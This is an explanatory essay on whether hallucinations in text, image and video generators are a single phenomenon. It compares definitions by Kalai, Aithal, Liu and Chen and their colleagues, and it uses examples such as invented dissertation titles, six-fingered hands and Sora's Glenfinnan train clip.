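# Is hallucination one phenomenon across text, image and video generation?

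## How text, image and video generators work, and what would make their errors one phenomenon

A "hallucination" is output from a generative model that is false, impossible or different from what the user asked for. A generative model is a program that produces text, images or video after training on a large collection of examples. People now use the word for the errors of chatbots, image generators and video generators, but computer vision researchers first used it as a neutral term for adding detail to blurred pictures of faces. Whether these errors have more in common than the name is debatable.

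### Three errors

On 9 May 2025 three popular chatbots gave three different wrong titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, lead author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which reports the test. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek's R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. Kalai wrote "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, so ChatGPT got only the university right. None of the chatbots searched the web, and the wording of the false titles gives no sign that they are wrong. Newer models still make this kind of error. *Evaluating large language models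 for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, reports asking three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. They answered with a mathematical term, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all wrong.

Image generators are notorious for hands. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a model on 5,000 images of human hands, and some of the hands it then generated had extra fingers or too few. A hand with six fingers is wrong in a different way from a false title. It makes no statement about anyone. It is simply not the kind of hand that the training images show. (A few people are born with six fingers, so "impossible" here means impossible for the ordinary hands in the collection.)

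The third error comes from Sora, a video generator that OpenAI announced in February 2024. OpenAI's *Creating video from text* includes a sample clip of a steam train on the Glenfinnan Viaduct, a railway bridge in the Scottish Highlands. The video shows two tracks, although the real viaduct has only one, and the train is on the right, although British trains keep left. The locomotive has a second chimney, the carriages vary in length, and one carriage bends along its length as it rounds the curve.

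This clip is the most useful of the three because it contains two different kinds of mistake. The second track is a fabrication, meaning a plausible but false claim about the world that a model has made up. Many viaducts carry two tracks, so a viewer who has never seen this one cannot spot the error. The video counts as a claim about Glenfinnan only because the prompt names the bridge; two tracks would have been fine if the user had asked for "a steam train on a viaduct". The bending carriage is an artifact, meaning a visible structure that could not occur in the kind of scene shown. It would be wrong on any bridge, so a viewer can spot it without knowing this one.

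A prompt mismatch is an output that does not show or say what the user asked for, whether or not it is realistic. OpenAI warns that Sora may confuse left and right. A realistic video of a dog running left is a mismatch if the user asked for it to run right.

These kinds can overlap. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July (or 7 March, as it wrote "03-07"), 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Each answer was a fabrication and also ignored the condition in the prompt. Text has no exact counterpart to the artifact. The closest is a string of nonsense, which the paper sets aside because leading language models rarely produce it.

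People understandably call errors in text, images and video hallucinations. In *Sora can't handle the truth*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called a sharp, detailed Sora picture of a monkey playing chess in a park the visual equivalent of "frequently wrong and never in doubt", a phrase he thinks also fits chatbots. But the term covers several kinds of error even within text. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on measuring how unsure a language model is, lists factual fabrication, inconsistency with instructions and failures of reasoning as forms of hallucination.

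### What a generator learns

Text, image and video generators all learn to imitate a training distribution, the pattern of probabilities from which their training examples come. Aithal and colleagues built a toy data set in which each example is a single number. They drew 50,000 numbers from three narrow bell curves of equal weight, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Each of the three clusters is a mode. The support is the set of values with a non-negligible probability, which here means three thin bands around 1, 2 and 3. A good generator should be able to produce 1.02 even if that exact number never appeared in training, because it lies inside a band. It should not produce 1.5, which is ten standard deviations from the nearest mode. The same idea applies in principle to pictures, but a picture consists of a very large number of values, so nobody can draw or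 list the bands. For text, the distribution is over strings of words.

Whether an image is inside the support depends on which distribution is meant. A picture of a two-track viaduct is inside the support of railway pictures in general but outside the support of accurate pictures of the Glenfinnan viaduct, which carries a single track.

### Producing text token by token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One of the DeepSeek models, for example, receives "DEEPSEEK" as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. In autoregressive generation the model produces its output piece by piece and predicts each piece from those before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

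p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model to give as much probability as possible to the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text. Later stages train it to answer questions as an assistant.

To generate an answer, the system feeds the prompt to the model, which returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the text ends with "dissertation is entitled" and the next word is "Boosting". Every later word depends on "Boosting", and the model continues with words that commonly follow it in titles about machine learning. The title can be fluent even if "Boosting" was wrong. No step in this loop checks the title against a library catalogue unless the system also consults a search engine or a database.

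### Turning noise into an image

Most image generators are diffusion models. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes how they work. In training, a forward process adds random noise to a clean image step by step until it looks like static. To generate an image, the model reverses this process, starting from static and removing a little noise at a time until the result resembles the training data.

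The noisy picture at step t has a simple formula:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is random noise, and a_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the end. The network receives x_t and t and predicts ε. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version, in which the training penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. If the user types a prompt, a separate network turns it into numbers that steer the denoising.

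Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the score, the gradient ∇ log p(x), which is the direction in which a small change to a noisy sample most raises its log-probability. Reversing the sign of the predicted noise and dividing by √(1 − a_t) gives the model's estimate of the score. In the three-cluster example, the true score of the clean data is −40 at 1.1, which pushes a sample down towards 1, and +40 at 1.9, which pushes it up towards 2. The push switches direction abruptly at 1.5. With enough noise, the three clusters blur into a single hump, and the score points towards the middle of that hump from both sides. A diffusion model has to learn the score at every level of noise.

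No step in this process counts fingers. The number on the finished hand results from many small changes towards more probable pixel values.

### Adding time

A video generator has to do all this for many frames. According to *Temporal Aware Pruning for Efficient Diffusion-based Video Generation* (2026), each frame must also fit its neighbours in content and motion, so the model has to handle appearance, movement and continuity at once.

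Doing so pixel by pixel would take too much computation, so most systems first compress the video. In Sora, according to OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), one network compresses the video into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent code. The system cuts this code into "spacetime patches", each of which covers a small area over a short stretch of time. A transformer, the type of network also used in chatbots, removes the noise from the patches, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Sora treats a still image as a video with one frame.

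*GRACE* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the common compression setting as a factor of 8 in each spatial direction and 4 in time. At that setting, a clip of 81 frames at 480 by 832 pixels shrinks from about 32 million pixels to a grid of 21 × 60 × 104, or roughly 131,000 positions, each holding several numbers. The diffusion model works only on that grid, so a flaw in the finished video could arise while the model removes the noise or when the decoder fills in the detail.

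Sora has no built-in rule that objects stay rigid either. OpenAI reports that the model was given no explicit bias towards three-dimensional space or objects, and that any consistency it shows came from training at large scale. This makes the bending carriage less surprising. In another of OpenAI's sample clips, archaeologists dig up a plastic chair that doesn't stay rigid.

Sora can generate a whole clip at once. Other systems make a long video one clip at a time, with each clip continuing from the last. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) shows errors growing over time in videos made this way.

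A generator's medium and its method are separate choices, although text is usually generated by autoregression and images and video by diffusion. Some video models, described by He and colleagues, work much like chatbots. An encoder replaces each patch with the closest entry in a fixed codebook, and the model then predicts the entries one after another. Diffusion can also be extended to text, as *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains, and Pham devotes a chapter to language models of this kind. In these models, the corruption replaces tokens with random ones or blanks them out. An ordinary chatbot and an ordinary image generator therefore differ in both medium and method, and either could cause a difference in their errors.

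### Four tests of sameness

Whether these errors are one phenomenon depends on which of four questions is being asked: whether one definition fits them all, whether they have one cause, whether the same warning signs reveal them, or whether the same remedies reduce them. It helps to take the questions separately, because people who seem to disagree may be answering different ones.

The existing definitions of hallucination do not obviously cover the same errors. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. Aithal and colleagues define it as a sample outside the support of the real data, or in a region of negligible probability. The first fits the dissertation titles and the second fits the hand. A single definition would have to be broad enough to cover both without also covering every spelling mistake.

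Cause is harder to test, because almost any two errors have the same cause if it is described loosely enough. Every generator here imperfectly fits a probability distribution to a finite set of examples, but that is equally true when the output turns out well. A useful account of the cause should predict which errors will appear, and changing the cause should change how often they do. There are serious candidates for both a shared cause and separate ones. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis of false statements does not depend on next-word prediction, so it might apply beyond chatbots. Aithal and colleagues trace impossible images to the way a network learns the score, a quantity that an autoregressive model does not estimate.

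Warning signs are measurements that a user or an engineer can use to spot outputs that are likely to be wrong. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, whereas a model that had reliably learned the date should have repeated it. The same check does not transfer directly to images. Two runs of an image generator should produce different hands, so a difference alone does not show whether either hand has the wrong number of fingers.

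One remedy is for a chatbot to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues (2026) propose ways of grading models that would stop penalizing this. An image generator could withhold a suspect picture, but calling that the same remedy would require an argument.

Fever shows how the answers can differ. Influenza and malaria both cause it. The same definition of fever covers both cases, a thermometer detects both, and paracetamol can lower the temperature in both. But influenza is a viral infection, while malaria comes from a parasite that only an antimalarial drug clears. Giving both patients the same treatment because they both have a fever would therefore be dangerous.

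Different processes in generators can produce errors that fit the same definition. A common cause might still leave different traces, because engineers can measure different things inside different systems. A common remedy may work without addressing the cause. For example, a careful human checker would catch both a false title in a text and a sixth finger in an image.

The errors also need not divide neatly into text, image and video. One model produced both the second track at Glenfinnan and the bending carriage in a single clip, but the track may turn out to be the same kind of error as the invented dissertation titles, and the carriage the same kind as the six-fingered hand.

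## Deciding what an output is false to

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for computer output since the 1980s, but the standard they checked the output against changed almost every time a new field adopted the word. A single definition for text, images and video has to either choose one of these standards or let each field specify its own.

### From a useful technique to an error

At first, hallucination was a goal. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) aimed to build a neural network that would clean up noisy fingerprint images. The network first had to produce clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input, a stage called "hallucination". Mjolsness would then adjust it so that a real, noisy print led to a similar but clean one. The patterns from the first stage didn't come from real fingers, so the only test was whether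 they looked like fingerprints.

In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) applied a stricter test by measuring how far each output was from the original photograph, pixel by pixel. They wanted to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance footage, some of only 12 by 16 pixels, to 96 by 128. For each point in the enlarged picture, their program searched a collection of sharp photographs for the face that most resembled the blurred one at that spot, and copied its fine detail. It then computed a picture that fitted both the blurred input and the copied detail. Baker and Kanade had originals to compare with the results because they had made the blurred inputs by shrinking sharp photographs. The program beat a standard interpolation method on faces but did worse on a set of mostly outdoor scenes.

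Eyebrows and lips came out clearly although the input contained little evidence of them, and Baker and Kanade counted this as a success. They also remarked that people would be much more confident about whether they had seen a person before after looking at the enlarged face, even though the enlargement had added no new information. The extra detail came from other people's faces. In 2004, *Face Video Hallucination*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, extended the technique to video, and "hallucinated" was again a term of approval.

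In machine translation, the word came to describe an error. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Here the output is judged against the sentence the system was supposed to translate. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday" being translated as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore".

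Summaries are harder to judge, because a summary can go beyond its source and still be right. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted any part of a summary that the document did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. They took 500 BBC news articles, each with four one-sentence summaries from computer systems and one by a BBC journalist, and had three people check each summary against its article. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations.

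One article in the collection is about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary called him "Nigel Goldsmith", though the article mentions no Nigel. Another's referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", wrongly combining a man and an office that both appear in the article. Maynez and colleagues call "Nigel" an extrinsic hallucination, because it comes from outside the document, and "former London mayor" an intrinsic one, because it misuses material from the document. The journalist's own summary gives the year of the election, 2016, which is correct but also counts as a hallucination because the article doesn't include it. Maynez and colleagues call such cases "factual hallucinations" and argue that they are acceptable if they improve a summary, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

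Ji and colleagues' survey instead defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The article about Goldsmith does not settle whether Khan had ever been mayor, so "former London mayor" would change from intrinsic to extrinsic under these definitions. In the survey, the source also depends on the task. It is a document when a system summarizes, a table of results when it reports on a basketball game, and world knowledge when it answers a question.

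World knowledge is a different kind of standard, because nobody can compare it with the output line by line. The popular use of "hallucination" nevertheless relies on it. In July 2021 Meta warned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, meaning "confident statements that are not true". The "plausible falsehood" of Kalai and colleagues follows the same usage. A journalist's "2016" would pass this test, although it failed the earlier one.

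By 2024 researchers were again using the word "hallucination" in image generation, now to describe a fault, but they disagreed on what the fault was. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) compares a generated image with the user's prompt and counts even one wrong letter on a sign. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) requires the image to conflict with facts or common sense, so failing to match the prompt is not enough. Aithal and colleagues instead compared generated images with the distribution of real ones.

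"Video hallucination" often refers to errors by models that describe videos rather than models that generate them. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for descriptions that are coherent and plausible but contradict what the video shows. The description is judged against the video, however strange the video's content. One of the tests the paper reviews, VideoHallu, uses clips from Sora and other generators, including one in which a watermelon stays intact after being shot. A model that says the watermelon bursts has hallucinated, even though the intact watermelon is arguably a hallucination by the generator that made the clip.

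### One rule with a variable standard

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that these uses belong together. In its opening example, a chatbot receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues argue that both researchers share the same idea of hallucination and differ only in what they check the answer against.

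The framework makes this choice explicit:

- The reference world, W, fixes what is true. It can be a document, a database, a position in a chess game or the known facts about a subject. Formally W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories of interaction (instructions and earlier dialogue, for example), and R is a set of rules about which states and histories can go together.
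- The view function, V(W, x), picks out the part of that world that the model can see when it receives the input x.
- The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when two sources disagree.
- The truth function, T_{W,P}(x, c), labels a claim c as true, false or unknown.

If C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, then y hallucinates exactly when

T_{W,P}(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y).

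In their example, a news article reports that TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, missing analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply chain disruptions, and the shares fell 8%. A model writes in its summary that TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and that Smith praised its strong performance despite supply chain challenges.

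The reference world is the set of facts in the article, which is treated as a complete and authoritative account. The model has access to the whole article, and under the conflict policy outside knowledge cannot override it. The summary's claim about revenue is true, but its claims that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that Smith praised its performance are false. Either false claim alone would make the summary a hallucination.

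Whether an unsupported addition counts as a hallucination depends on how strictly the evaluator reads the word "complete". Suppose the summary had added that TechCorp has its headquarters in Ohio, which the article does not mention. If everything the article omits counts as false, the addition is a hallucination, even if TechCorp really is in Ohio. If the addition counts as unknown, it is not a hallucination, because only false claims are. In a similar case, a chatbot gives a population of two million for Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and Liu and colleagues label the claim unknown. So the framework covers extrinsic hallucinations, which were most of the hallucinations Maynez and colleagues found, only if the evaluator reads "complete" strictly or also checks the summary against the wider world.

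The rule also doesn't match the way Liu and colleagues explain it. They describe hallucination as "inaccurate world modeling", meaning an error in the model's internal picture, and distinguish it from errors of incentive, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. But the rule is applied only to the output. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three false birthdays for Kalai, each was a hallucination by the rule, but comparing them with a birth certificate would not show whether the cause was a faulty internal picture or a trained habit of guessing. Liu and colleagues accept elsewhere in the paper that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate through overconfidence. The rule seems a better guide than the explanation because it leaves the cause open.

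### Objections to the framework

One of three objections that Liu and colleagues consider is that hallucination is mainly a calibration problem, in which models answer when they should admit that they are unsure, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Liu and colleagues agree that abstaining would prevent many false claims, but they give the counterexample of an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) whose internal picture of a web page lacks the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent might report that it does not know how to continue. It would then make no false claim but would still fail at the task, because its picture of the page would still be wrong.

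Better access to information, through search engines or better use of memory, helps with only some errors, though a different objection holds that it is what models mainly need. In the framework, retrieval widens the view V, which helps when the answer is a fact in some document. It helps less when a model misreads what it has found, and does not help when the model has to work out the answer, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

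The third objection is practical and bears most directly on text, images and video. Engineers may not need an agreed definition of hallucination, because they have made progress without one, using separate tools for separate tasks: measures of faithfulness for summaries, knowledge bases for factual questions, and programs that check an agent's actions. Liu and colleagues reply that a common structure explains why a remedy works for one task and fails for another. Retrieval greatly reduces false answers to factual questions, where the reference world consists of documents outside the model, but it barely helps with executing code, where the reference world is the state of the program. The framework also explains how a model can get better at faithful summaries and worse at facts, since the two tests use different reference worlds.

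They concede that the framework leaves several choices to whoever designs a test. Open questions have no complete reference world, so the designer needs a bounded substitute, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a known date. The choice of conflict policy can be subjective. The designer also has to decide how to divide an output into claims, which is manageable for a three-sentence summary but much harder for a picture.

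### Two definitions that include pictures

Aithal and colleagues do without claims altogether. They write q(x) for the probability of a sample x under the real data distribution (strictly a density, if x is a number or an image) and define the set of hallucinations as

H_ε(q) = {x : q(x) < ε},

where ε is zero or vanishingly small. In their three-cluster example, the density at 1.02 is about 2.5, and at 1.5 it is about 10⁻²¹. A bell curve never quite reaches zero, so a small positive ε is needed to put 1.5 in the set.

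The definition is exact when somebody has written down the rules for the data. One of their data sets consists of small black-and-white pictures that may contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, with at most one of each, so a generated picture with two triangles is a hallucination. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025) adds a data set in which each picture has one to three shapes, all of the same type. In that data set, two triangles are fine, but a triangle next to a square is a hallucination. Whether two triangles are an error depends on the reference world, which here is a distribution and can change as freely as a source document can.

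Nobody can write down q for photographs. Triaridis and colleagues judged generated hands by whether they departed from expected anatomy, which requires knowledge of hands rather than a measurement of probability. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of object, they concluded that hallucinations "cannot be strictly defined" and used indirect measures, such as the share of generated images that fall inside an estimate of the support. They also point out that a generator should be able to blend some features of its examples. A skin tone between two others gives a valid new hand, but a blend of two finger positions may give the wrong number of fingers. Telling valid blends from invalid ones also requires knowledge of hands.

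*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as any inconsistency between the output and "either the input conditions or established world knowledge", both for models that describe pictures and for models that make them. A conflict with the input is a "faithfulness" hallucination, such as pears in place of peaches, or a triangular clock when the user asked for an oval one. A conflict with world knowledge is a "factuality" hallucination, such as a laser beam that does not bend when it enters glass.

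The two halves are not always easy to separate. Chen and colleagues classify an abdominal X-ray, generated where a chest X-ray was expected, as a factuality error, although it looks just as much like a prompt mismatch. Their reason for treating the errors together is that describing and generating pictures share problems, such as poor matching between words and images and biased or insufficient training data. But the definition itself is broad because it joins two standards with "or", and any two standards could be joined that way.

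The table applies the three definitions to the errors described at the beginning and to a picture of a dragon that a user asked for.

| Output | A claim is false in the reference world (Liu and colleagues) | The sample is outside the support (Aithal and colleagues) | The output conflicts with the prompt or world knowledge (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False dissertation title or birthday | Yes | No for plausible text; yes if q covers only true text | Yes |
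| Second track at Glenfinnan | Yes, if the clip counts as a claim about the real viaduct | No for railway scenes in general; yes for accurate views of this viaduct | Yes |
| Six-fingered hand | Only if the picture counts as a claim about ordinary hands | Yes for ordinary hands; no for all human hands | Yes, if ordinary anatomy is the standard |
| Bending carriage | Only if the clip counts as a claim about how real carriages move | Yes | Yes |
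| Dog running left when the user asked for right | No, if the prompt is only an instruction | No, unless q depends on the prompt | Yes |
| Dragon, as requested | No | Yes for photographs; no for fantasy art | No by the prompt; yes by a literal reading of world knowledge |

The birthday example is a problem for the support-based definition. "3 July" is an ordinary thing to write after "birthday", so the false sentence lies well inside the distribution of plausible text. Restricting q to true sentences would exclude it, but choosing q would then already require separating true sentences from false ones. A fixed threshold also works poorly for text, because every long passage is improbable. If each token in a 100-token answer had a probability of one in ten, the whole answer would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even though it might be entirely correct.

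Hands raise a different problem, because some people have six fingers. A realistic picture of a six-fingered hand is therefore within the support of a distribution that covers everyone's hands. But a generator that gave every tenth person six fingers would clearly be faulty, because such hands would appear too often, and nobody could detect this from one picture. Adding the existence of six-fingered people to Chen and colleagues' "established world knowledge" would not help either, since every six-fingered hand would then be consistent with it.

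The dragon is the hardest case for the survey's definition, because a picture can follow the prompt exactly and still conflict with what people know about animals. Chen and colleagues surely did not mean the definition to cover it. A sensible evaluator would give the prompt priority over facts about animals, which is the kind of conflict policy Liu and colleagues want people to state. The same applies to text. Maynez and colleagues observe that a system that continues a story has to hallucinate, because the task requires invention.

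### What a picture claims

In all four of Liu and colleagues' worked examples, the output is words or an action. If a picture makes no claims, C(y) is empty, so nothing in it can be false and it cannot count as a hallucination. That result makes sense for the dragon but is strange for the six-fingered hand, which is among the best-known examples of what people call hallucination.

One of the four examples suggests a way round this. A user tells an agent to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and the agent tries to click "Submit" anyway. Liu and colleagues treat the attempted click as a claim that there is a Submit button. If a click can be treated as a claim, then presumably a picture can too, but somebody still has to decide which claim to attribute to it.

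*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* takes the claims from the prompt and checks whether the picture conflicts with them. This catches the dog running the wrong way. It would miss the second track at Glenfinnan unless the checker also looked up facts about the viaduct, because a user who names the viaduct is unlikely to mention how many tracks it has.

A test in *EviScene* (2026) takes the claim from the image instead. A model has to identify the main real-world fact or situation in the image and judge whether it is correct, without reading in anything more specific than the image conveys. Signs of AI generation are not proof either way, so the bending carriage would not determine whether the clip is correct. The second track might not count as an error either. If the main fact is that a steam train crosses the Glenfinnan Viaduct, the clip is correct, since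 steam trains do cross it.

The opposite policy would treat every visible detail as a claim. Suppose a picture contains 100 checkable details, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A real photograph of the viaduct shows thousands of details, down to the stains on the concrete, and we can't expect a generator to match them all. If one false claim is enough to make an output a hallucination, this policy would count practically every generated picture of a real place as one.

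An output can also show something without asserting it. The same picture of the Moon made of cheese could illustrate a children's story or a hoax. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) gave image generators false claims and required them to express a judgement of each claim in a picture. The instructions told the generators not to "merely illustrate the claim without taking a position", and suggested symbols, labels or readable text as ways to take one. A language model then decided what the judgement was, using the picture and any text extracted from it.

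Whether a picture is true or false therefore seems to depend on its caption, prompt or use. The second track at Glenfinnan is false only because the prompt names the bridge. Whether the bending carriage is false depends much less on the words around it, although it would not be false if the caption were "a rubber toy train".

### How much a wide definition explains

Someone who favours unity can still fit the artifacts into the framework by reading one implied claim into every realistic picture, that it could be a picture of the kind of scene it shows. The truth function then returns "false" whenever q(x) < ε, which makes the support-based definition a special case of the framework, with a distribution as its reference world. This works formally, and it matches how people react to a sixth finger, which is to think that no ordinary hand looks like that.

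The drawback is that the evaluator has supplied the claim, and could do the same for almost any fault. A misspelled word would become a false claim about spelling, and a dull picture a false claim to be what the user wanted. For text, the framework does exclude some errors. In chess, a weak move is a planning error, but the statement that White can capture the black queen is a hallucination if a pawn stands in the way. The framework can separate the two because the statement is plainly a claim and the move is not. Without an equally clear rule for pictures, the definition would be so broad that almost any fault in a picture would count as a hallucination.

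A wide definition of hallucination can still be useful if it leads people to ask what the reference world is in each case, because the answers differ in ways that matter. The number of tracks at Glenfinnan is a recorded fact about one place, so a photograph of the bridge could supply it. How carriages hold their shape is a regularity that applies to every train, and one more photograph of this bridge would do little to teach it. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' example, the success of retrieval is predicted by whether the reference world consists of documents or the state of a program, not by the fact that both errors are hallucinations. Only a study of the generators can settle whether two errors with similar reference worlds also arise in similar ways.

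## Tracing the cause of false statements in text

A language model trained on error-free text could still make up birthdays. Kalai and colleagues first set out a statistical explanation for this in September 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining produces a model that fabricates facts it had no way to learn, and that later training fails to stop this because most tests score a guess at least as highly as "I don't know".

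### From writing to classifying

The first part compares writing a statement with deciding whether a given statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model gives every statement a probability, so it can do the second task crudely by accepting statements whose probability is above some threshold and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly at this test must also produce errors when it writes, unless its probabilities are badly out of line with the training text.

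The test consists half of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half of errors, drawn at random with equal chances. The bound is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

and its symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of valid outputs and E is the set of errors. Together they make up all the plausible outputs, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of outputs in each.
- err is the probability that the model produces an output in E.
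- err_iiv is the share of the test that the model gets wrong when the threshold for accepting a statement is a probability of 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. Let T be the set of outputs to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where p̂(T) is the total probability of those outputs under the model and p(T) is their total probability in the training distribution.

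Suppose a model is asked for one person's birthday, with 365 possible dates, and has learned nothing about it. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, correctly for the 364 false dates and wrongly for the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

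A model that has learned many birthdays does better. With a misclassification rate of 0.10, one valid date for every 364 false ones and a δ of 0.01, its error rate when generating text is at least 0.20 − 0.0027 − 0.01, or about 0.187, which is nearly one in five. (If "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer, |V|/|E| becomes 2/364 and the result is about 0.185.)

The factor of two comes from considering the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When it accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. When it rejects valid statements, the model must give outputs below the threshold about the same total probability as the training text gives those statements, or δ would be large. Very little of that total can go to valid outputs, because there are only |V| of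 them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

δ matters because some models never make an error. One that answers every question with "I don't know" is an example. If the training text always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on an answer that never occurs there, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. A model that only repeats its training documents also makes no errors, but it gives no probability to all the valid text it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues cite related theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid outputs or miss part of the valid range.

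Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It usually minimizes the average of −log p̂(x) over the training distribution. Suppose the outputs in T have 70% of the model's probability but make up only 60% of real text. Scaling their probabilities down slightly, and the others up, would reduce that average, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment has not finished training. Results for OpenAI's GPT-4 are consistent with this. After pretraining, its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

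### Facts that appear once

The bound does not explain why a model would misjudge statements. It would misjudge those about birthdays because no pattern connects a person to a date. A model therefore cannot work out a stranger's birthday the way it can work out the plural of a word it has rarely seen.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose a collection contains ten mentions of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two people whose obituaries appeared in a local paper. Two of the ten mentions are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation would be something new. By this estimate, about 20% of further questions, drawn in the same way, would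 be about people whose birthdays are not in the collection.

The model may have memorized both obituaries perfectly. Its errors come from people it has never seen, and the singletons only indicate how many such people to expect. Kalai and colleagues use this reasoning in their example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

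The "about" depends on the amount of data. The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% and reads

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a million examples, the third term is about 0.118, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, before subtracting δ. With a billion examples, the term shrinks to 0.005 and the guarantee rises to about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the estimate is close to the best possible in this setting. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

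The setting is idealized. Each fact has one correct answer, chosen at random and written in only one way, and the questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Real users may ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, which would make false statements more common.

### Errors despite repetition

Singletons explain invented birthdays better than invented dissertation titles, although the title of Kalai's own dissertation is one of the best-known examples in this literature. Authors publicize their work, so a title usually appears on a personal page, in a CV and in several reference lists. Kalai and colleagues accept that the singleton rate for publications should be low and that language models have often made up references anyway. They suggest that the model may be at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database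 would.

Their simplest example of a poor model is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability after both prompts. If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, even with unlimited training data.

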